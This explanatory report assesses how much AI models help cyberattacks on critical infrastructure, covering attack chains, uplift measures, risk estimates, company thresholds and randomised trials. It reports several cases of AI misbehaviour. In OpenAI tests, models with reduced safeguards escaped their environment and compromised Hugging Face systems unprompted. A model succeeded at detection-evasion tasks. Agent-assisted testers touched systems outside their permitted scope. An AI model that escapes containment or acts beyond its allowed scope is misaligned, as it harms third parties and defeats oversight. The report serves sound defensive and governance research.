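# How far AI models help cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and government systems

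## Critical systems, how they are attacked, and what uplift means

Critical infrastructure means the services whose loss would quickly harm the public, such as water, power, transport, health care and communications. Computers run nearly all of these services, and people were breaking into those computers long before AI models could help. AI models, chiefly the large language models that write text and computer code, can now do some of the work that human attackers do. How much they add depends on what attackers could already do without them and which part of the work used to slow attackers down.

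### What counts as critical

The US legal definition of critical infrastructure, adopted in 2001 shortly after the September 11 attacks, covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for Congress, lists 16 official sectors and notes that private companies own much of the infrastructure in them, so protection often depends on what those companies are willing and able to pay for. Officials have struggled to apply such a broad definition. The government's database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, by which time it included petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter priority list had 1,404. Because an "attack on critical infrastructure" can mean an incident at a nuclear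 plant or a stolen password at a small town's water office, it is useful to check what was attacked.

This list includes some government systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) sorts the official sectors by what an attacker is likely to want from them. Government facilities, defence contractors and communications attract spies, while energy, water and chemical plants attract saboteurs because their control systems operate physical equipment. The paper groups hospitals with banks because both have money and data worth stealing.

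### Office computers and industrial ones

Government departments and company headquarters run mostly on information technology (IT), such as laptops, email and databases. Pumps and circuit breakers depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical processes. Much of the direct control of equipment in OT comes from programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that operate pumps, valves or machines.

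According to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards agency, office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT equipment typically lasts ten to fifteen and some systems last more than twenty. Many plants therefore depend on software whose maker no longer issues fixes. Where a fix does exist, the vendor and the operator both have to test it, and installing it requires an outage scheduled days or weeks ahead, because a treatment plant cannot restart at any time. For some PLCs, no anti-malware software exists. An office usually puts the confidentiality of its information first, while a plant puts human safety first and keeping the process running second.

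A weakness that an office closes within days can stay open in a plant for years, so old, published knowledge remains useful to attackers. But much of the equipment is proprietary, and making a physical process go wrong in a chosen way takes engineering knowledge that stealing email accounts does not. Plants once relied on keeping their control networks physically separate from all other networks. NIST warns that this is no longer enough, because operators increasingly connect operational technology (OT) to office networks.

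### Weaknesses and the attack chain

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, equipment or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or procedure that turns a vulnerability into unauthorised access or control. An unchanged factory password is as much a vulnerability as a programming error, and using it requires no code. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so defenders have no patch to install. Finding one can take specialists months, according to the Google DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). Attackers can get published vulnerabilities far more easily, and these may work just as well against a fifteen-year-old controller.

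An attack usually takes several stages, from choosing a target to causing the intended effect. Security specialists call this sequence an attack chain. Rodriguez and colleagues use a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious file or tool, delivers it, uses a vulnerability to get it running, installs something to maintain access, opens a channel for remote control, and finally carries out the purpose of the attack.

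In *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the security training institute SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, divide an attack on an industrial target into two stages. An intruder completes the first by getting into the control network, which SANS and E-ISAC do not yet call an attack on the control system. The second stage is producing a physical effect, and an intruder can complete the first without knowing how to do that.

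Murray and colleagues turn the chain into arithmetic. They treat every step as necessary, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each step, given success so far:

P(attack) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A hypothetical attack with five steps shows why this matters. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time and the fifth succeeds 5% of the time, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. An AI model that made the four easy steps certain to succeed would raise that to 5%. A model that improved only the hard step, to 50%, would raise it to 33%. Multiplying the rates is crude, since real attackers can partly succeed at a step or find a way around it, but it explains why Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, picked out seven typical attack chains,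 and examined which stages had taken a lot of time, labour or knowledge, or had been hard to repeat at scale. They worry that AI could suddenly make one of those stages easy. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in a passage quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, finds particularly strong evidence that AI helps with discovering software vulnerabilities.

### Uplift and its four forms

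Uplift is the extra success, speed or reach an attacker gains from AI, compared with the same attacker using other available means. A chatbot that explains a published vulnerability gives almost no uplift to someone who would have found the same explanation with a search engine ten minutes later. AI companies' risk thresholds use similar language. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

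Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to measure it. Researchers should test people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI model alone, and people working with the model. The uplift ratio is then

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI)

If 10% of unaided people finish a task and 30% of those with AI do, U is 3. If nobody finishes unaided, the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat U as infinite in that case and consider it a reason for the closest scrutiny, since the model has enabled someone to do what they could not do before. U can mislead when success rates are low. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% gives the same U as a rise from 10% to 50%, so readers also need the raw rates.

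The comparison also goes out of date. Murray and colleagues used a baseline in which attackers had no useful AI, and built it largely from statistics covering the preceding two or three years. By late 2026, an attacker's "other available means" include last year's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the maker's control. A new model may be much more useful to an attacker than a 2022 search engine but only slightly more useful than a free model from last spring. Studies that don't state their baseline are therefore hard to use.

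Four different things can happen when attackers get AI, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the rest.

AI may enable people to carry out attacks when they previously could not, or enable those who could attack only poorly defended targets to reach well-defended ones. Murray and colleagues grade operations from hobbyists up to the most capable states, and they left hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure out of their scenarios as unrealistic. If AI made such attacks realistic, far more people would pose a potential threat.

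AI may make already skilled attackers faster. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are easy to speed up, whereas monitoring, coordinating and repairing are not. Speed helps an attacker most against a slow defender, such as a plant that needs three weeks' notice for an outage.

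AI may also let the same attacker hit more targets at once. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that labour used to limit the number of attacks, because most stages needed a skilled person and skilled people can only do so much in a day. Substituting AI for that labour could produce far more attacks, even if their quality did not improve. For a country with thousands of small utilities, that increase may matter more than any new technique.

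Finally, agents may replace people. An agent is an AI model given tools and a goal, which it pursues through many steps on its own. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tests this by returning to an earlier RAND trial, in which people with the chatbots of August 2025 and eight hours to work almost never solved the harder challenges. An agent running on models available in April 2026 solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, on instructions that contained no real security knowledge. A person did little beyond restarting stuck processes. When the person does so little, comparing people with and without AI measures almost nothing about the person, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues want the model tested alone as well. The RAND systems had no defenders watching them, so the result is much stronger evidence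 that agents can solve the exercise than that they can avoid being caught.

### Why a test score is not uplift

Developers often report a model's scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a specially prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. A high score shows that the model can do certain tasks, but not how much it adds to what an attacker could do without it, or whether those tasks are the hard part of an attack.

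Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that risk depends on how often attackers use a capability and how much damage follows. Attackers adopt a tool when it cuts costs, scales up an operation, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. Their example is phishing, in which deceptive messages trick people into giving up access or money. Language models write such messages well, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another group's count fell sharply that year when a provider of free web addresses shut down. They infer that the difficulty of writing messages was probably never what limited phishing, though they allow that criminals may just have been slow to adopt the tools. Their reasoning about risk does not depend on these figures, which predate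 capable agents and cannot settle what happens in 2026.

Test scores can also understate how much a model could help an attacker, because testers give the model one set of tools and a determined attacker may build a better one. Murray and colleagues use test scores but call them an imperfect proxy for risk, and they ask experts to estimate how each level of performance would affect each step of an attack.

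### Three attacks from before AI help

In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, which the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, began taking over PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and other agencies described the campaign in *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023). According to their updated advisory, the group had compromised at least 75 devices in the United States by January 2024, including at least 34 in water and wastewater systems. The owners had connected the devices to the internet with the default password or no password. The intruders displayed a political message and stopped the controllers from working as intended, and the agencies warned that such access could have led to worse physical effects.

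On 23 December 2015, intruders attacked three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes of one another and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. SANS and E-ISAC found no exploit code. The attackers got in by deceiving office staff with infected documents, stole credentials, and then opened the breakers through the companies' own control systems. Weak monitoring could have let them study the networks for six months or more beforehand. SANS and E-ISAC judged that the attackers' greatest strength was their capacity for long reconnaissance and a synchronised attack on several sites, ahead of their tools or technical expertise. Even so, their report rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low.

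A year later, attackers built the expertise into software. The first publicly known malware aimed at grid operations took down a substation just before midnight on 17 December 2016, according to a conference talk by Slowik (2018). The utility switched to manual control and began restoring power within 30 minutes.

AI could have added little to the break-ins at the water systems. Once an attacker had found an exposed device, success without AI was already close to certain, so the uplift ratio could hardly rise above one. AI could have increased only the number or pace of break-ins. The case also fits poorly with the rule that hobbyists cannot attack critical infrastructure, because the attackers had state backing but their method did not require it. The rule is more reliable for sabotage of a whole facility than for an attack on a single exposed controller. Changing the password is still the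 cheapest remedy for this kind of attack, and water systems have remained a target, with further attacks in 2026.

The Ukrainian attacks leave far more room for uplift, because few groups can spend months of expert attention on learning someone else's control room. A model that could do that learning would remove the bottleneck. Attacks on known but unpatched vulnerabilities fall between the two extremes. Sperisen and colleagues note that unskilled attackers used to need code from better programmers to exploit these vulnerabilities, and that an agent can now write it on request. Their challenges covered networks and ordinary operating systems, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to industrial equipment.

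### Images, sound and speech

Multimodal models take in or produce images, sound or video as well as text. Vaccaro and colleagues mention this as a normal feature of current frontier systems. It matters for infrastructure because attacks there involve more than code. The intruders in Ukraine worked through operators' screens, and once flooded a power company's call centre so that customers could not report the outage. Other attackers use voice phishing, deceiving someone by phone or voice message into giving access, information or money. A model that reads screenshots, imitates a voice or transcribes recordings might do some of this work. But people can already do all of it, so a cloned voice counts as uplift only to the extent that it fools more victims, or costs less per victim, than a human caller would.

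## Threat models and risk estimates

A threat model describes who might attack what, by which steps, and with what result. Analysts need one because a score on a hacking exercise doesn't measure how many attacks will happen or how much damage they will do. Getting from the score to those estimates requires assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

### Google DeepMind's search for expensive stages

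Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind look for the stages of an attack that AI could make much cheaper. They propose re-estimating the cost of each stage in a fixed set of typical attacks as models improve, a method borrowed from the way statisticians track inflation by repeatedly pricing the same basket of goods.

The basket draws on the 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI, along with incident databases and security companies' reports. The paper refers to seven attack types but describes only six: phishing, malware, flooding a service until it stops, intercepting communications, attacking the databases behind websites, and zero-day attacks. Murray and colleagues, who reuse the list, give the seventh as planting hostile code in web pages. Sabotage of industrial equipment is not a separate type, although Stuxnet, the malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, appears as an example of a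 zero-day attack. The records show what attackers tried to do with AI, such as researching published vulnerabilities or polishing fraudulent emails, but not how often they succeeded.

The team then worked with outside partners to write 50 new challenges aimed at the costly stages. They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with a tool for running commands and 30 turns per attempt. The model solved 12 of the 50: both warm-up tasks, six of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. (The paper also lists a hard task as solved in 10% of attempts, so one of those figures must be wrong.) The model succeeded in 16% of its 1,270 attempts.

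The model did best at avoiding detection and covering tracks, which few other evaluators had tested. It solved 40% of those challenges, compared with 30% of those on writing malware, 11% of those on reconnaissance and 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the field has neglected evasion. The 40% needs some discounting because, as they note, evasion tasks required shorter runs of error-free commands, and the model did far better when it could see how the detection worked. Against a simple detector, it succeeded in 44% to 50% of attempts with that information and in 5% to 10% without it.

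They judged that the model could neither carry out a whole attack nor significantly assist a high-impact one. That judgment covered one early-2025 model and is now out of date, since by April 2026 RAND's agents were solving every challenge in RAND's own exercise. The method is still useful for asking which stage of an attack takes substantial resources. For an attack on a particular plant, that stage may well be learning how the plant works, which none of the paper's sample challenges tests.

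### From test scores to expected damage

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, go further and try to put a price on the risk. They estimate four quantities for each kind of attack and multiply them:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They make the estimate once for a world without useful AI and again for attackers whose AI can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They then calculate two ratios. "Efficacy uplift" is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, and "volume uplift" is the number of attempts with AI divided by the number without it.

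Two of the nine scenarios concern infrastructure. In both, a team one grade below the most capable states breaks into a facility's office network, crosses into its operational technology and sabotages it. The facility is small in one scenario and large in the other.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine gave estimates, discussed them and revised them, but only for ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other scenarios, including both infrastructure ones, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the only one where the two groups could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers,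 were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

With the AI of October 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage by top-tier states and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a statistical quirk in how those experts stated their uncertainty.

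In the infrastructure results, as AI improves, the number of attackers targeting large facilities grows faster than the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large facilities grow less. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of 2025 could not help much with sophisticated exploits against a large facility, but that a model able to solve every task in the two benchmarks probably could. Those benchmarks consist of competition puzzles and flaws in ordinary software. Neither covers industrial control, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a model could help sabotage a plant.

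Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they publish so that experts can identify the particular estimate they dispute. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends the reliance on judgement by pointing to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert estimates for the risks of power plants. The comparison is limited because criminals, unlike reactors, change their methods when defences improve.

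### What a fixed bottleneck does to the sum

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year to break into the control networks of water plants, and 1% succeed, which gives 10 break-ins. If AI then doubles the attempts to 2,000 and raises the success rate to 1.5%, there are 30 break-ins. Volume uplift is 2 and efficacy uplift is 1.5, so together they triple the number of break-ins.

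An intruder who wants to cause a chosen kind of physical damage also needs to understand that one plant. Suppose 5% of intruders do.

| Invented assumption | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins to the control network | 10 | 30 |
| Sabotage, if 5% of all intruders know the plant | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sabotage, if the 1,000 extra attempts come from newcomers who never know the plant | 0.5 | 0.75 |
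| Sabotage, if AI also raises the 5% to 50% | 0.5 | 15 |

In the second row, the bottleneck lowers the totals but does not change the ratio. AI still triples sabotage, but that means one more incident a year. The third row is probably closer to what happens when AI draws in beginners, where attempts double but half of them can never end in sabotage. As long as only 5% of successful break-ins lead to sabotage, sabotage could not exceed 5% of attempts even if AI made every break-in succeed. If AI also supplies the plant knowledge, sabotage increases thirtyfold, and nearly all of the change comes from a step that a break-in test would not measure.

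The bottleneck limits only the attacks that depend on it. The 30 intruders could still steal data, demand a ransom or stop equipment. The CyberAv3ngers group stopped Unitronics controllers in 2023 without a deep understanding of the sites.

### The thresholds at which companies act

AI companies use threat models to decide when a model needs stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two levels for cybersecurity.

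OpenAI rates a model "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse. It must also protect the model from theft and, before using it widely inside the company, guard against the model itself misbehaving.

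A model is rated "Critical" if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that, given tools but no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them, across many "hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. Under the framework, OpenAI would then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

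OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model more plainly, as one that can either develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Zero-days appear in both the High and Critical definitions, but a Critical model can develop exploits of every severity, across many hardened systems, without human involvement.

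Words such as "hardened" and "many" leave the company a lot of room for judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, argues that the document is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally give no required level of assurance. Both levels also concentrate on well-defended targets, which is a problem for infrastructure because some of it is poorly defended, such as water controllers with factory passwords. A model well below High could help someone find more of these controllers.

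The Critical rule was first tested in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, and it paused internal work with that model wherever the work did not yet meet new security controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, and began rewriting the framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, with a Critical rating and stronger protections. In practice, the threshold led to more controls and a short, partial pause, which the rule's conditional wording allows.

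Rodriguez and colleagues describe what Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework prescribes when tests reveal a dangerous capability. The company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds filters and misuse detection, and then checks whether these measures are strong enough for the threat. It sets out the result in a safety case, a structured argument about how likely misuse is and how bad the consequences would be.

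### Official forecasts and what followed

In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which uses set phrases for probability. The NCSC thought AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, increasing the frequency and intensity of threats. It thought it was "highly likely" that the most significant development would be AI that helps find vulnerabilities and write exploits. Attackers were already exploiting newly disclosed vulnerabilities within days, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten that gap further, adding to the threat to critical infrastructure and especially to poorly secured operational technology. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not keep up.

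The assessors called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 and thought skilled people would have to stay involved. They also expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations.

The forecast about vulnerabilities has held up well. By 2026, NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* told organisations that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. The forecast about autonomy seems to have held up much less well. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can finish alone. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and two later models exceeded both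 trends.

A real intrusion has also happened without a human directing it. During OpenAI's internal tests in 2026, models running with reduced safeguards got out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had instructed the models to target the company. No criminal or state launched the attack, so it does not show whether attackers have automated their operations, but it weakens the argument that skilled people would have to stay involved. The assessors had said "unlikely" rather than impossible, and they warned in the same document that technical surprise was likely.

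Other predictions are hard to check. In January 2024 the NCSC forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It didn't state how large the increase would be or estimate how many attacks would have happened without AI, so almost any rise would fit the forecast.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers and defenders can use the same kinds of model, so faster attacks do not necessarily cause more damage. The argument that attackers gain more rests on the claim that reliance on human labour has held them back. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to war, where cyberattacks have achieved less than early theorists predicted. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian communications and energy at the start of the 2022 invasion did limited damage, and Ukraine recovered quickly. The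 paper attributes this to limits on how fast human analysts can pick targets, how many campaigns a team can sustain, and how soon it can rebuild its tools after using them. The scholar Maschmeyer had earlier found that attackers who gain speed, intensity or control tend to lose some of the other two.

Bahrami and colleagues argue that automation can remove these limits, and they propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. A single six-hour power cut is a nuisance, but if a new attack lands every five hours, the power stays off. The argument is largely conceptual, and two of the five authors work for Dreadnode, a company that builds offensive cyber agents. The argument is more convincing about speed than about control. The paper notes that cyber weapons are sensitive to changes in the target's systems, and operators under repeated attack can disconnect equipment and run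 it by hand, which is how the Ukrainian utility began restoring power in 2016.

Those who expect AI to help defenders more than attackers have a good argument. A software maker has the source code, can check it with the best available model before release, and can fix a flaw for every customer at once. An attacker has to find a flaw that the maker missed, and if both sides use equally good models, the easy ones should run out. Defenders can also stop an attack by blocking any one of the steps it depends on. OpenAI is more cautious, describing a "defender's window" in which AI gives defenders a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage before strong offensive capabilities become widely available. OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling its models to defenders, though that does not affect whether the argument is sound.

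How much faster exploits matter depends on how quickly people install fixes. In an invented example, an office installs a fix three days after it is announced and a plant installs it after 200 days, while attackers need five days from the announcement to produce an exploit. The office is never exposed, and the plant is exposed for 195 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the office is exposed for two days and the plant for 199. The plant's exposure barely changes because it was already exposed for most of the 200 days.

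The number of announced flaws matters more to the plant. If defenders' AI doubles that number, the office installs twice as many fixes, while the plant has twice as many published weaknesses left unpatched until its next outage. More people can also exploit those weaknesses now that AI agents write the code. Defensive searching can therefore leave slow patchers worse off for years, even as it makes newly built equipment safer. How much worse off depends on how many of those flaws attackers would have found anyway, which nobody knows.

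So the defence argument is convincing for software that updates itself, but much less so for a fifteen-year-old controller. The NCSC expected this divide, and saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. Plant operators can protect controllers without a patch, for example by taking them off the internet, and AI could help find the exposed ones. But this argument is about who ought to gain from AI, and the measured benefits to defenders are a separate question.

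## Randomised trials of people working with and without AI

The risk estimates of Murray and colleagues depend on how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success, which they estimated by asking experts and simulated experts. Researchers can also measure this in a randomised trial, where they give volunteers the same tasks and randomly choose who gets AI. The two groups should then be similar in skill and determination, so a difference in results too large to be due to chance comes from having the AI.

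### Meta's volunteers in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), an early study without randomisation, tested Meta's Llama 3 405B model with 62 Meta employees. Half were specialists in offensive security and half had technical jobs in other fields. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking exercise with only ordinary tools such as search engines, then an hour on a different exercise of similar difficulty with the model available as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed.

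With the model, the non-specialists completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each, while the specialists completed 6% fewer and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither group's result was statistically significant. No non-specialist finished a whole exercise, and the phases that non-specialists completed faster would have been short even without the model.

Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes the differences between people, which is useful in a small study. But everyone worked without AI first, so anything they learned in the first hour made the AI look better in the second. Wan and colleagues also note that the AI could have looked worse because the second hour sometimes ran into people's scheduled meetings, and because some participants let the model finish long answers, thinking the observers wanted complete output. Most of these effects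 would have cancelled out if half the volunteers had started with the AI. The study didn't find an effect, but it could have detected only a large one.

### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, half with AI tools and half without. They sorted participants by skill, from novices to technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

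The exercises covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, each with a series of questions, so the researchers could see how far people got as well as whether they finished.

AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed, with or without AI.

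The uplift ratio depends on the completion rate without AI as well as the gain in percentage points. If AI raised completion by 18 points, from 30% to 48%, the ratio would be 1.6. The same gain from 5% to 23% would give a ratio of 4.6, and most of the people who succeeded with AI would have failed without it.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI taught people some basics, or encouraged them enough to keep going, but helped less with the work that followed. They advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. Part of the pattern may have arisen because people who got stuck early provided little evidence about the later questions, where AI might also have helped.

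The speed gains were 2.2-fold for novices and 1.4-fold for technical participants, but neither was statistically significant, and both leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish slowly when they would otherwise have given up, including their times would make the measured speed gain smaller.

Aguirre and colleagues also found that refusals made participants less efficient. Half of the participants with AI had a model decline to answer at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up attempts. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards.

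### Why "not significant" is not "no effect"

A result is statistically significant when luck alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Small trials leave a lot of room for luck. Researchers usually express this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated trials, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. For a difference between two success rates, the interval extends on either side of the result by roughly

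margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people in the two groups.

For example, if each group had 40 people and about half of them succeeded, the margin of error would be about 22 points. An 18-point gain would then have an interval from −4 to +40, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a very large help. Splitting 157 people evenly into two skill levels, each with and without AI, would give groups of about 39, but this example is not a reconstruction of RAND's figures.

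Researchers would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 18-point gain at these success rates, and almost 1,600 in each group to detect a 5-point gain. Trials are rarely that large. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 110 people split into two equal groups and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 19 points.

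Results on the harder attack chains are even less informative. If all 40 people in a group fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. That rate would matter if thousands of people were willing to try to break into a water company. A trial in which nearly everyone fails can show that success is uncommon, but it can't show whether AI has made it several times more common.

The 18-point gain may still be partly or entirely due to luck, since statistically insignificant gains are often not real. The RAND result makes it unlikely that 2025 chatbots let most novices complete difficult attacks in a day, but it doesn't rule out that they substantially helped a minority.

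### A trial with a 2026 model

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, found a much larger effect. They recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. They matched the participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair AI. Thirteen of the 20 people in each group had sustained or extensive experience, and nobody was a complete beginner.

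The people with AI used Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets a model write code and run commands, connected to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They were supervising an agent, whereas Meta's volunteers had asked a chatbot for advice. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same simulated company network, starting with one internet address and a statement of which systems they were allowed to test. A firewall separated the outer systems from three internal networks.

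Experts checked the participants' reports against evidence of what they had done, then graded each distinct finding from 1 point (information with no demonstrated harm) to 8 points (complete control of a system). The same finding earned the same points in either group.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
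| Reached an internal system | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur in about one in 2,500 trials. Of the people without AI, 15% reached an internal system, compared with 65% of those with AI, an uplift ratio of 4.3. A rough calculation that ignores the pairing gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24 to 76 percentage points for this 50-point difference. A trial of 40 people is therefore large enough to detect an effect of this size.

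The model's help was also cheap, at roughly $7.50 per participant, or about 5% of what they earned. But the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, and the best score with AI was 135. People without AI also made 16 discoveries that nobody with AI made, 11 of them in the two most serious grades.

The 1-in-2,500 figure makes the result look more certain than it is, because it accounts only for differences between people, and everyone attacked the same network. Of the 13 AI users who got inside, 12 went in through the same application. Two people without AI got in through a different device, which no AI user breached. If the network had not included the application most AI users went through, the gap between the groups might have been much smaller. Testing the same 40 people on ten networks would give better evidence about AI than testing 400 people on this one.

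Human persistence still mattered. When one participant's model reported that it had run out of ways to get further, the participant told it to keep looking, and it found another way in. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped. In a single run without a person, the same model scored 76, above the average for people with AI, but never reached an internal system.

The AI group made 505 out-of-scope testing attempts, compared with eight in the other group, though four people account for most of them. This is a problem for companies that hire testers. Criminals have no permitted scope, but a criminal who loses track of which machines an agent is touching might set off an alarm or break something by accident. In a plant, breaking something could be worse than setting off an alarm.

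Yu and colleagues and RAND got different results, but their trials differed in too many ways to isolate the reasons. Yu's participants were more skilled, and they used a newer AI that could act on its own. Yu's trial also used a points score, which captures partial progress that RAND's pass-or-fail measure missed. Finally, Yu and colleagues chose a model that would seldom refuse requests during authorised testing. Any one of these differences could explain much of the gap.

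### Whether novices gain more than experts

RAND's and Meta's results both suggest that AI helps novices most, but the evidence is weak. In the illustration with 40 people per group, the 13-point difference between the results for novices and technical participants would have a margin of error of about 31 points. This is wider than the margin for either result alone because the difference combines the chance variation in all four groups.

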